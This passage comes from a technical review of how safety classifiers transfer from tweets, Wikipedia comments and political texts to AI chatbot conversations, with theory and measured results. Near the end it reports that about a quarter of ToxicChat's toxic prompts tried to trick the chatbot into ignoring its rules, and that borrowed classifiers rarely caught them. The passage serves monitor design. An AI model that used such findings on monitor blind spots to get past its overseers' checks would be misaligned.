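The correction doesn't change the order of the texts, so it can't improve a ranking. The developer can use it to set the threshold, but only if the extreme scores are accurate, because the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, which hardly matters on balanced data, matters a great deal here.

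Under label shift, a change in the base rate changes the probability that a given text is unsafe only if the text is ambiguous, even though the text and the policy stay the same. A text that could never come from the safe class is unsafe at any base rate, so label shift and covariate shift can both hold for it. A text that could come from either class is less likely to be unsafe in a medium where nearly everything is safe.

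Lipton and colleagues consider label shift a natural assumption when the class produces the data, as when a disease produces symptoms. During an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same. With a monitor, the reply usually comes first, and a rater then labels it according to a policy. Label shift can still hold in this case, but it isn't guaranteed.

### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

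The correction needs the new base rate, which a developer without target labels does not know. But the developer can count how many replies the classifier flags. With recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

flag rate = *r*π + *f*(1 − π), so π = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Lipton and colleagues develop this estimator for any number of classes and prove that it converges to the right answer under three conditions. Label shift must hold, the training data must contain every class that occurs in the target medium, and the classifier's outputs must differ between classes (with two classes, *r* must differ from *f*). The classifier need not be accurate, or even unbiased. Epidemiologists used a similar estimator in the 1960s to correct screening tests.

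The estimates were accurate in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs. The researchers had produced the shift by changing how many images of each class went into the data, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held.

A monitor's estimate of how many replies are unsafe is much more sensitive to errors in the false positive rate than to errors in recall. If a classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01 flags 1.2% of replies, the estimated share of unsafe replies is (0.012 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.22%. But if the false positive rate in the new medium is actually 0.012, the correct answer is zero, because safe replies account for all the flags. If it is 0.008, the answer is about 0.45%. An error of the same relative size in recall, 0.72 instead of 0.9, would only change the estimate to 0.28%.

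These differences in the false positive rate are smaller than most developers could detect. Even if label shift holds exactly, measuring a rate of 1% on 10,000 safe texts gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%, so the base rate could be from zero to 0.45%. With a false positive rate above 1.2%, the formula gives a negative base rate. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a classifier, which keeps training stable. But a developer should treat a negative estimate as a warning that one of the rates is wrong.

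Lipton and colleagues also suggest a way to check the label shift assumption. The developer weights the proxy texts so that their class shares match those estimated for the target texts, then compares the two collections. Under label shift, they should differ only by chance. However, when one reply in a thousand is unsafe, even a complete change in what unsafe replies look like would hardly affect the comparison.

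### A bound on error in the target medium

Covariate shift and label shift each hold part of the distribution fixed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take another approach. They do not require any part to stay fixed, and instead bound the damage by how much the media differ. For every classifier in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features,

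target error ≤ proxy error + ½*d* + λ,

plus an allowance for the limited number of texts.

**Proxy error** is the share of texts in the proxy corpus that the classifier gets wrong.

The **distance** *d* measures how much proxy and target texts differ in ways this family of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on proxy texts and at some rate on target texts. Half of *d* is the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs. The distance depends only on the texts, so the developer can estimate it without labels.

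**λ** is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the family achieves, where total error is its error on the proxy corpus plus its error in the target medium.

To prove the bound, let *h* be the developer's classifier and *h\** the one that achieves λ. In the target medium, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½*d* more often there than on the proxy corpus, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The error of *h* in the target medium is therefore at most its proxy error plus ½*d* plus the two errors of *h\**, which sum to λ.

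Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell proxy texts from target texts. If it misclassifies 45% of each, as it might with two successive versions of one chatbot, the distance is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. With a proxy error of 5%, the bound on target error is then 15% plus λ. If the separating classifier misclassifies only 2% of each, as it might with forum comments and AI replies, the distance is 1.92 and the bound exceeds 100%, so any classifier satisfies it.

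A classifier may still work well when the bound on its error exceeds 100%. The media may differ only in length and layout, which need not affect its decisions. The bound also covers the worst pair of classifiers in the family, and the developer's own classifier may be far from that worst case. But even a fairly tight bound is of little use when unsafe replies are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a classifier could miss every unsafe reply and still meet a guarantee of at most 15% error.

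The developer can measure the first two terms but not λ, because one of the two error rates in λ is for the target medium, and measuring it requires labels from that medium. Suppose a forum's moderators remove medical advice, but a health chatbot is meant to give it. The chatbot's replies look the same whether or not its policy permits them, so the developer cannot learn which rule applies from unlabelled replies, however many there are.

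The choice of classifier family affects both unknowns, λ and *d*. A rich family can contain a classifier that recognises the medium and applies the forum's rules to comments and the chatbot's policy to replies, which makes λ small. But it can also contain classifiers that disagree on one medium and agree on the other, which makes *d* larger. With a more restricted family, *d* shrinks but λ grows.

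A few target labels help a good deal. Ben-David and colleagues analyse classifiers trained to minimise α × target error + (1 − α) × proxy error, where α sets how much the target labels count. The best α depends on the distance between the proxy and target data and on the amount of each. In their sentiment classification test, intermediate values of α did better than training on only one source or weighting all examples equally.

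### Two targets that look the same

The bound leaves open whether another method could work without one of its terms being small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: covariate shift, a small distance and a small λ. A small distance and a small λ are enough together, as the bound implies. Without target labels, covariate shift combined with only one of them is not enough for any method.

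In one published construction, the proxy texts sit at the odd-numbered points on a line, the target texts sit at the even-numbered points, and each classifier in the family is a single cut-off. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of the proxy texts as of the target texts, so the measured distance between the two distributions is tiny. All the proxy texts are safe, but the target texts could be all safe or all unsafe, and the developer would have exactly the same data in both cases. The trained classifier's error rates on the target texts in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

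Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no text occurs in both media and so none can have two different labels. Long texts come close to this in practice. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than samples, the same input is unlikely to turn up on both sides, so almost any labels are consistent with covariate shift. For a developer who moves from forum comments to AI replies, the assumption that the same text gets the same label is therefore nearly useless, even though it is nearly always true. A useful assumption would be that *similar* texts get the same label, but the developer then has to decide which similarities count. Shared words may not be enough, because a calm explanation of fasting and calm encouragement to starve may have most of their words in common but need different labels.

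The same paper shows that importance weighting can do great harm. Suppose proxy texts are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and all are labelled "unsafe" except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which are labelled "safe". All the target texts lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must call everything below a cut-off unsafe and everything above it safe. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies only the last tenth of the proxy texts but calls every target text safe. Weighting counts only that last tenth, so it moves the cut-off to 1 and calls every target text unsafe. This corrects every error if the target texts are in fact unsafe, but makes every prediction wrong if they are safe. The developer can't tell which has happened without labels for the target texts.

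These are constructed worst cases, and the paper acknowledges that adaptation clearly works in practice. They rule out a general guarantee, but a given forum classifier may still work well on a given chatbot. They also show how useful a target label can be, since in the example with odd and even points a single labelled target text would resolve the ambiguity.

Unlabelled replies are still useful. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the proxy and target media are related, the number of texts needed grows without limit as the number of possible texts grows. In some of the settings they study, though, most of those texts can be unlabelled ones from the target medium, and the classifier needs no more labelled proxy texts than in ordinary learning.

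### Features that hide the medium

Since the developer can measure the proxy error and the distance, it is tempting to train a network to make both small. In domain-adversarial training, one part of the network turns each text into a list of numbers, its features. A second part predicts the label from the features, and a third tries to guess which medium the text came from. The training rewards features that help the label predictor and mislead the medium guesser. If it succeeds, the features are domain-invariant, meaning that their distribution is the same in both media. (Its measured effect on classifiers for harmful text is a matter for the evidence on deployed systems.)

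*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the worst case. Proxy texts lie between −1 and 0 on a line, and those above −½ are unsafe. Target texts lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are unsafe. A classifier that flags everything between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both sets. If the network adds 1 to the proxy texts and subtracts 1 from the target texts, both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so the features are perfectly invariant. But the unsafe proxy texts are now in the upper half and the unsafe target texts in the lower half, so any classifier that is perfect on the proxy texts is wrong about every target text. Both measurable terms are zero, while λ, which nobody can measure, has risen from 0 to 1.

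An example from Johansson and colleagues is easier to adapt to text. Imagine a forum where all the harmful comments are rude and all the harmless ones polite, and a chatbot whose harmful replies are all polite and whose harmless ones are all rude. Half of the texts in each medium are harmful, so half are also rude. Content and tone each predict the forum's labels perfectly, and each has the same distribution in both media. A network that keeps only content will classify every chatbot reply correctly, while one that keeps only tone will get every reply wrong, yet both do equally well on the training objective. Tone is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm.

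The failures in these examples could be bad luck, but failure is certain when the base rates differ and the features have the same distribution in the proxy corpus and the AI's replies. Any classifier that uses only these features then flags the same share of texts in both. Suppose that half of the proxy corpus is unsafe but only one reply in a thousand is. A classifier that is perfect on the proxy corpus flags half of that corpus, so it also flags half of the replies, nearly all of them wrongly.

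Moving the threshold afterwards does not fix this. To match the distributions, the network had to give about half of the harmless replies the features of unsafe forum comments, and the proxy labels cannot help separate those replies from unsafe ones.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result that allows for imperfect matching. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

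proxy error + target error ≥ ½ (distance between the label shares − distance between the features)²,

whenever the labels differ more than the features do. For base rates of 50% and 0.1%, the distance between the label shares is about 0.55. With perfectly matched features, the two errors must therefore add up to at least 15%. If the features are allowed to differ by 0.3, the minimum falls to about 3%. The simple argument about flag shares gives a much higher minimum for perfect matching, 49.9%, so this bound is a loose one.

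Zhao and colleagues tested domain-adversarial training on images of handwritten digits from different datasets. Accuracy on the target data rose quickly at first and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source data used for training kept improving. A developer without target labels would not see the decline.

One remedy is to match features within each class instead of overall, which is the idea behind *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020). This allows the base rates to differ, but the developer has to know or estimate the target's base rate, which raises the difficulties described above. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists the question of when class shares can be aligned without target labels as an open problem.

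### Noisy labels in a changed medium

If label errors depend only on the true class, and only the base rate changes between the proxy data and the target medium (label shift), then the classifier with the highest AUC on the noisy proxy labels also has the highest AUC in the target medium, because AUC does not depend on the base rate. The developer does not need to know the noise rates or the new base rate.

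Uncorrected label noise can produce an impossible estimate of the base rate. The classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate appeared to have 72% recall and a 5.5% false positive rate when measured on contaminated piles. Putting those figures into the formula with a flag rate of 1.2% gives an estimated base rate of −6.5%. The developer has to correct for the noise before correcting for the shift, which is another reason to check the "safe" pile carefully.

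All of this assumes that safe texts look the same in training as in use, and that unsafe texts do too. The assumption fails when the training labels follow rules specific to one medium. Suppose 15% of the comments removed from a forum only criticised the moderators. Labelling these comments unsafe is wrong under the chatbot's policy, and because they share a subject, a classifier can learn to flag that subject, just as it could the dialect in the earlier example.

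How much harm this does depends on where the classifier is used. Suppose it flags 90% of harmless texts that criticise moderators. If such texts make up 0.2% of the acceptable comments on the forum, they add about 0.2 percentage points to the false positive rate there. The flaw does no harm for a cooking assistant, which never writes such texts. For an assistant that helps people appeal against account bans, such texts might make up 20% of acceptable replies and would add 18 points.

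Relabelling a sample of the proxy corpus will expose the problem only if the raters apply the chatbot's policy. The labels are correct under the forum's rules, so raters who applied those rules would find no errors. Even raters who apply the chatbot's policy can judge only what is in the corpus.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) treats label noise as a kind of distribution shift in which the texts stay the same but the label probabilities change. It defines a measure, relative signal strength, of how well the noisy probabilities for each text transfer to the true ones. Its bounds support training on noisy labels as if they were clean, and a simple classifier trained this way on general-purpose image features achieved state-of-the-art results on a set of photographs with human label errors. This approach is less useful for a forum's own rules when comments that criticise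 moderators are nearly always labelled "unsafe". The noisy labels for those comments are usually wrong, and more of them would only make the classifier more confident in the error.

The table lists the assumptions, what breaks each of them in AI conversations, and whether unlabelled replies would reveal it.

| Assumption | What breaks it in AI conversations | Can unlabelled replies reveal the breach? |
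|---|---|---|
| Overlap: every kind of reply also occurs in the proxy corpus | Long structured replies, code and tool use, which forum comments seldom resemble | Yes, though a classifier may separate the media by harmless differences in layout |
| Covariate shift: the same text gets the same label | A different policy, or a label that depends on a prompt the classifier does not read | No |
| Label shift: safe texts look the same as before, and so do unsafe ones | An update that removes only the crude failures, or a new kind of misuse | Partly: changes in safe replies show, but changes in rare unsafe ones hardly do |
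| Recall and false positive rate carry over, so the flag rate gives the base rate | Harmless replies about crime, medicine or fiction that the classifier flags more often than the proxy texts | Only when the estimate is impossible, such as a negative base rate |
| Small distance between the media | Differences in length, tone and format | Yes |
| Small λ: one classifier works in both media | Forum rules that the chatbot's policy contradicts, or polite replies that do harm | No |
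| Equal base rates, for domain-invariant features | Balanced training data and rare unsafe replies | Partly: a low flag rate suggests it, if the false positive rate carries over |
| Label errors depend only on the true class | Labels from keyword lists, or from a forum's own rules | No; raters must relabel proxy texts under the chatbot's policy |

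## Experiments between human-written media

The theory lists the assumptions that a borrowed classifier depends on, but doesn't show how badly they fail between real media. Researchers first measured this on human-written tweets, Wikipedia discussions and political texts. The results don't cover users' prompts or an AI's replies, but these media have thousands of human labels of their own, so researchers can compare a borrowed classifier with one trained on the target medium.

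### Training on one dataset, testing on another

In a cross-dataset experiment, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, then test it on unseen texts from that dataset and on texts from another. The datasets rarely use the same labels, so researchers first merge them into two classes. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, did this for four sets of English tweets, three named after their lead authors (Waseem, Davidson and Founta) and the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID). They counted both "hate speech" and "offensive language" in Davidson as abusive. Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, merged ten datasets into "hate" and "not hate", and counted only Davidson's 1,430 hate speech tweets as hate, not its 19,190 offensive ones. A classifier trained on Davidson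 therefore learns a different task in each study.

The main weakness of this design is that a lower score on the new dataset could be due to different texts, a different definition of abuse, or both, and the experiment doesn't show which.

These studies usually report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all classes, which adds another complication because it depends on the base rate. A classifier with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a macro-F1 of 0.80 if 26% of tweets were abusive, as in Waseem, but 0.71 if 77% were, as in Davidson. This nine-point drop would occur without any change in what abusive or harmless tweets look like.

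Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on each dataset and tested it on all four. The table gives their macro-F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on Waseem | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

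*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a widely used review, summarises these results as drops of 2 to 30 points. But in the table, classifiers lost up to 35 points compared with their scores on their own test sets, and one gained 14.

The gain occurred because OLID is a harder test than Founta. The classifier trained on OLID scored 0.77 on OLID and 0.92 on Founta, still slightly below the classifier trained on Founta. Comparing classifiers on the same test set is more useful to a developer, because it shows how much the score drops when the training data comes from another dataset. The classifier trained on Founta scored 19 points lower on OLID than on its own test set, but only 3 points lower than the classifier trained on OLID. The classifier trained on Waseem scored 35 points lower on Davidson than on its own test set, and 41 points lower than the classifier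 trained on Davidson.

Waseem was a poor source partly because its compilers published tweet identifiers instead of texts, and users or Twitter had since removed many of the tweets. Swamy and colleagues could retrieve only 17 of the original 1,972 racist tweets, along with 2,910 sexist ones. Their classifier therefore learned to detect little besides sexism, and was then tested on general abuse in the other datasets.

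### Authors, keywords and definitions

Yin and Zubiaga's review compares eight studies of this kind, published between 2018 and 2020. In several of them, systems previously considered state of the art lost about 30 points of macro-F1 on a new dataset.

Some of that loss came from inflated scores on the original data. Two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in Waseem, and their tweets were in both the training and the test set, so a classifier could score well by recognising how those two people write. In another case, researchers balanced their data by copying examples from the rarer class before splitting it into training and test sets, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both. These classifiers were worse than they looked even on their own medium, so the fall in their scores overstates how much performance they lost by moving to another.

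Sampling methods also biased these datasets. Under 3% of social media posts are offensive, so the compilers searched for likely cases, often with lists of slurs. In the Waseem dataset, "football" and "announcer" are among the words most closely associated with hate speech because the search brought in many sexist tweets about women in sport. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, reduced such biases and found that published scores had been much too high, most notably for datasets built by focused searches instead of random sampling.

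Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, counted slurs and swear words in Davidson, Founta and AbuseEval, a relabelled version of OLID. At least one of these keywords appears in 99% of the tweets in Davidson, 32% in Founta and 15% in AbuseEval. The classifier trained on Davidson depended on keywords the least. In that dataset, 96% of harmless tweets also contain a keyword, so finding one is little help in predicting the label. In Founta, 87% of offensive tweets contain a keyword but only 8% of normal ones do, and the BERT classifier trained on it was the most likely to flag harmless tweets that contained swearing. All three classifiers tended to treat tweets without keywords as harmless, although 74% of the abusive tweets in AbuseEval have none.

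The human raters contributed to this. Founta's crowd workers got only brief definitions, while Davidson's raters were told not to judge by isolated words. Founta's workers labelled as hateful at least one tweet that used a reclaimed slur in a friendly way, so Founta's labels contain some of the errors a keyword filter would make.

Definitions also differ in how they treat slurs. A tweet that uses a racial or sexist slur is hate speech under Waseem's guidelines, but under Davidson's an offensive word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful. The same tweet can therefore be hate speech in one dataset and not in the other, which is concept shift.

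Yin and Zubiaga also trained classifiers on two datasets and tested them on the third, with separate classes for abusive, offensive and normal tweets. Classifiers trained on both sources scored 0.57 on AbuseEval, against 0.54 for the better single source, and 0.64 on Founta, against 0.63. On Davidson they did very slightly worse than the better single source. Classifiers trained on the target dataset scored 0.63 on AbuseEval, 0.74 on Founta and 0.75 on Davidson, so adding a second source dataset closed little of the gap.

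### What the harmless Wikipedia comments were about

*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) links failed transfer to a problem in the harmless examples. The abusive examples are also a plausible cause, because they are few and varied.

The training data were about 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Ten crowd workers judged each comment, and 15,362 comments were labelled toxic by majority vote. The test data were tweets from the Founta and Waseem datasets.

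To find out what the comments were about, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without using the toxicity labels. It produced 20 topics. They read the ten most typical words of each and sorted the topics by hand into three categories:

- **General:** two topics with words such as "think", "want" and "life", covering 26% of comments.
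- **Offensive or about identity groups:** seven topics, including swearing, religion and nationality, covering 20%.
- **Specific to Wikipedia:** eleven topics with words such as "edit", "article", "delete" and "copyright", covering 54%.

The Wikipedia topics made up 58% of the harmless comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. In one of these topics, 0.4% of more than 10,000 comments were toxic. A classifier could therefore do fairly well by learning that talk about editing is harmless, a shortcut that is of little use on Twitter.

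To test whether this mattered, they trained BERT classifiers on comments from one category at a time, keeping the number of toxic and harmless examples the same. The classifier trained only on the Wikipedia topics caught more of the offensive tweets than the other classifiers did, but it also wrongly flagged far more of the normal ones. It had learned what harmless comments about Wikipedia look like, and it classified anything else as toxic.

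The researchers then removed the Wikipedia topics from the full training set. The table shows the share of tweets in each class that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Class of tweets | All comments | Without harmless comments on Wikipedia topics | Without any comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist (Waseem) | 26% | 30% | 28% |
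| Racist (Waseem) | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal (Founta) | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing only the harmless comments on these topics improved every class. The gains were small, but the change in the number or balance of examples does not easily explain them. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko varied the ratio of toxic to harmless comments, recall and accuracy on normal tweets moved in opposite directions. Tripling the size of a balanced training set made no difference.

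Removing all comments on the Wikipedia topics helped less and hurt the detection of racism. But it needs no toxicity labels, so a developer can do it before paying anyone to label the data. Here, that would have cut the labelling by more than half.

On Wikipedia's own test set, macro-F1 was 0.89 with or without these comments. The shortcut did no harm there because the test comments covered the same topics as the training comments. A developer who tested only on the proxy corpus would have had no reason to look for the shortcut.

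The table also suggests that the change in what counted as a violation hurt the classifier's performance more than the change of platform. All the test texts are tweets, so the change of platform is the same in every row, yet the original classifier caught 94% of the abusive tweets and only 26% of the sexist ones. Wikipedia's "toxic" label covers rude or disrespectful comments that might drive someone out of a discussion, which is close to Founta's definition of abuse but not to Waseem's definition of sexism. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the definition, because the compilers of the two Twitter datasets also searched for tweets in different ways.

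These experiments may also explain a disagreement about which datasets transfer well. Swamy and colleagues concluded that adding more harmless examples can hurt transfer, while Wiegand and colleagues got the best results from the datasets with the least abuse. In Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's experiments, a balanced training set and one with ten harmless comments for each toxic one gave nearly the same macro-F1, 0.896 and 0.899, but the balanced set gave higher recall and more false positives. This trade-off matters a good deal for a monitor, and macro-F1 alone doesn't show it.

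### From party manifestos to speeches

Topic classification provides a cleaner test, because political scientists have applied the same topic definitions to several kinds of text. In *Cross-Domain Topic Classification for Political Texts*, Osnabrügge, Ash and Morelli trained a simple word-based classifier on about 115,000 statements from party manifestos in seven English-speaking countries. Trained coders had assigned each statement to one of eight categories, such as "economy" or "external relations". To test transfer to another medium, the researchers coded 4,165 texts from speeches in New Zealand's parliament under the same scheme. Accuracy was 0.641 on unseen manifesto statements and 0.507 on the speeches. With a finer scheme of 44 topics, accuracy was 0.538 on the manifesto statements and 0.410 on the speeches.

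Aßenmacher, Sauter and Heumann (2023), in *Classifying multilingual party manifestos*, repeated the test with BERT. Accuracy rose to 0.698 on manifestos and 0.561 on speeches, but the gap between them stayed at nearly 14 points. Upgrading the model therefore does not necessarily make it transfer better.

They then varied the time and country of the manifestos as well as the genre, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The figures below are for English texts.

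| Test texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unseen statements from the same manifesto collection | 0.687 |
| Manifestos from 2019–2022, after the training data end | 0.678 |
| Manifestos from a country left out of training (average of seven) | 0.603 |
| Speeches in New Zealand's parliament | 0.567 |

The passage of time made almost no difference, even though the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had given politicians new things to write about. Testing on a new country lowered scores by about 8 points, and testing on a new genre lowered them by about 12. Training on text from the same country did not make up for a change of genre. A classifier trained on New Zealand manifestos scored only 0.567 on New Zealand speeches, while one trained without those manifestos scored 0.627 on them.

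Part of the drop in accuracy on speeches came from a change in the mix of topics. "Economy" and "welfare and quality of life" account for about 57% of manifesto statements, and the classifier handles both well. The most common category in the speeches is "political system", at about 26%, which was already difficult to classify in manifestos. Macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, fell by only about 7 points, compared with 12 for accuracy.

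But label shift does not seem to explain everything. The classifier often assigned speeches on other subjects to "political system", perhaps because members of parliament refer to bills, ministers and procedure whatever they are discussing. If so, the texts within each category also differed from the training texts.

### Machine labels from the target medium, human labels from elsewhere

A developer with unlabelled texts from the target medium can have a language model label them, which risks labelling errors, or can use human-labelled texts from another medium, which may differ from the target texts. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers built in these two ways.

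ParlaCAP is a multilingual model that sorts speeches from European parliaments into the 21 policy topics of the Comparative Agendas Project, an international research network, plus "other". It was fine-tuned on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model, which labelled 1,200 speeches from each of 29 national and regional parliaments for about $100. ParlaCAP was compared with nine existing classifiers, which other researchers had trained on human-labelled texts such as party documents, news, laws and budgets. A human annotator labelled the test speeches, between 824 and 876 in each of four languages.

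| Classifier | English | Croatian | Serbian | Bosnian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| ParlaCAP | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Best of the nine with human labels | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| The one trained on budgets | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

ParlaCAP beat the best of nine competitors by 6 to 9 points of macro-F1 and roughly matched GPT-4o, which had produced its labels. The comparison slightly favors the competitors, because the best of them was chosen using the test results. A developer choosing in advance would probably have picked "parlspeech", whose name suggests parliamentary speeches, and which trailed ParlaCAP by 8 to 12 points. Parlspeech may also have been trained on such speeches, in which case not all nine competitors were trained on a different medium.

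ParlaCAP also had the advantage of a base model that had already been trained on 1.7 billion words of parliamentary proceedings before fine-tuning. When Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues instead fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, the general-purpose model underlying the competitors, on the GPT-4o labels, it led the best competitor by only 2 to 6 points. This lead is the fairer measure of what the labelled speeches contributed. Some of it may arise because GPT-4o and the human annotator used the same topic descriptions, while the competitors' training labels came from other projects.

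The way the test speeches were chosen may also have raised the scores. To get enough examples of each topic, the researchers had GPT-4o label 10,000 speeches per language and drew 40 from each of its categories. If GPT-4o tends to mistake speeches about culture for speeches about education, few of the mislabelled speeches will be drawn, because they are mixed in with many genuine speeches about education. A classifier that has learned the same mistake then loses fewer points for it than it would on a random sample.

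Human labels are noisy too. When three people labelled about 400 of the Croatian speeches, their agreement with one another ranged from 0.59 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.60 to 0.64. If the human labels used to train the competing classifiers were about as unreliable, ParlaCAP's machine labels put it at no disadvantage, and training on the right kind of text should have made it more accurate. The result supports using machine labels when the machine is about as reliable as a person. It does not show how much worse the machine labels could get before borrowed human labels became the better choice, or whether language models are reliable enough at labelling unsafe text.

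With unlabelled texts from the target medium, the researchers could also look for rare cases. Only 145 of the original 34,800 speeches were about public lands, and the first version of the classifier scored an F1 of 0.30 on that topic. The researchers searched the parliamentary records for terms such as "national park" and "forest fire", had GPT-4o label the results, and found another 779 examples. After they added these, the score rose to 0.80. Someone building a monitor could try the same with rare unsafe replies, if those replies contain distinctive words.

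However, according to Yin and Zubiaga's review, a BERT classifier that Caselli and colleagues trained on expert-labelled tweets did better on a separate, crowd-labelled set of tweets about women and immigrants than a classifier trained on that set. Caselli and colleagues credited the quality of their labels and their larger dataset. Both sets came from Twitter, so the borrowed texts were much closer to the target than budgets are to parliamentary speeches, and the better labels had less mismatch to overcome.

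Developers who can label some target texts can combine them with borrowed data. Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, compared simple classifiers on nine datasets and found that those trained on one dataset failed to generalise to the others, and that having at least some target data was important. They also tested a method that gives each feature one shared copy and one copy per dataset, so that a word can have the same effect in every dataset or a different effect in each. Combining borrowed and target data this way beat training on the target data alone in most cases, especially when a large borrowed dataset supplemented a small target one.

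## Experiments with classifiers moved to AI conversations

People mostly ask chatbots questions and give them instructions, which they seldom do in tweets or on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and a request can be harmful without containing a rude word. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much this affects classifiers trained on older media. Most of their tests use prompts from users, and fewer use replies from an AI.

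### ToxicChat

In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first toxicity dataset from real conversations between users and an AI system. They randomly sampled the first messages people sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. The finished dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.1% are toxic. Each label applies to the user's prompt, regardless of the chatbot's reply.

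Four of the researchers labelled the prompts. They all started with the same 720 and agreed on 96% of them. To save work on the rest, they ran the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia, and counted every prompt that scored below about 0.04 as harmless without reading it. Of the first 7,599 prompts, 4,668 scored below this threshold. The researchers labelled the other 2,931 by hand, and later another 2,756 to enlarge the test set.

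The filter is also a classifier moved to a new medium. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, it caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts in the test data. Lin and colleagues used it only to discard prompts with very low scores. In the trial, this would have discarded one of 48 toxic prompts, but with so few cases, the true share of toxic prompts discarded could be as high as 11%. These are probably the prompts that least resemble a rude Wikipedia comment, so the label errors are instance-dependent.

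They scored classifiers only on the prompts that people had labelled, which keeps the filter's mistakes out of the results but makes the test less like the traffic it came from. If the filter missed few toxic prompts, about 13% of the hand-labelled ones are toxic, nearly twice the share in the whole dataset. Flagging prompts that the filter set aside also doesn't lower a classifier's score.

Lin and colleagues compared proxy corpora by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model, on each of six older datasets, on all six together, and on half of ToxicChat. They tested every version on the other half of ToxicChat.

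| Training corpus | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tweets labelled for hate speech | 22.6% | 15.9% | 0.186 |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 0.284 |
| ToxiGen (statements written by GPT-3) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 0.305 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from the web) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 0.477 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 0.516 |
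| All six together | 50.2% | 37.2% | 0.427 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 0.721 |

Of the older corpora, the one closest to the target medium did best, but its F1 varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 8 points) that its lead over RealToxicityPrompts may be luck. Pooling all six did worse than using either of the best two alone. A developer who can't tell which corpus is most suitable might pool them to be safe, but here pooling lowered F1 by 9 points.

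About a quarter of the toxic prompts were attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. The classifier trained on the pooled corpora caught 5% of these, while the one trained on ToxicChat caught 84%. Tweets and online comments contain nothing like these prompts, so reweighting those examples would not have helped.

Ready-made classifiers did no better. HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, caught 77% of the toxic prompts, but only 6.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. That is below the base rate, so random flagging would have been more precise.

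Lin and colleagues also trained a classifier on Vicuna's replies instead of the prompts, and F1 fell from 0.721 to 0.633. Using both gave 0.726, which is not significantly different from using the prompt alone. The labels still described the prompts, so the experiment measured how well a classifier could detect a toxic prompt from the reply. If Vicuna politely refused a toxic request, the refusal counted as a toxic example. The lower F1 therefore does not show that unsafe replies are harder to detect than unsafe prompts.

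### Current guard models on the same prompts

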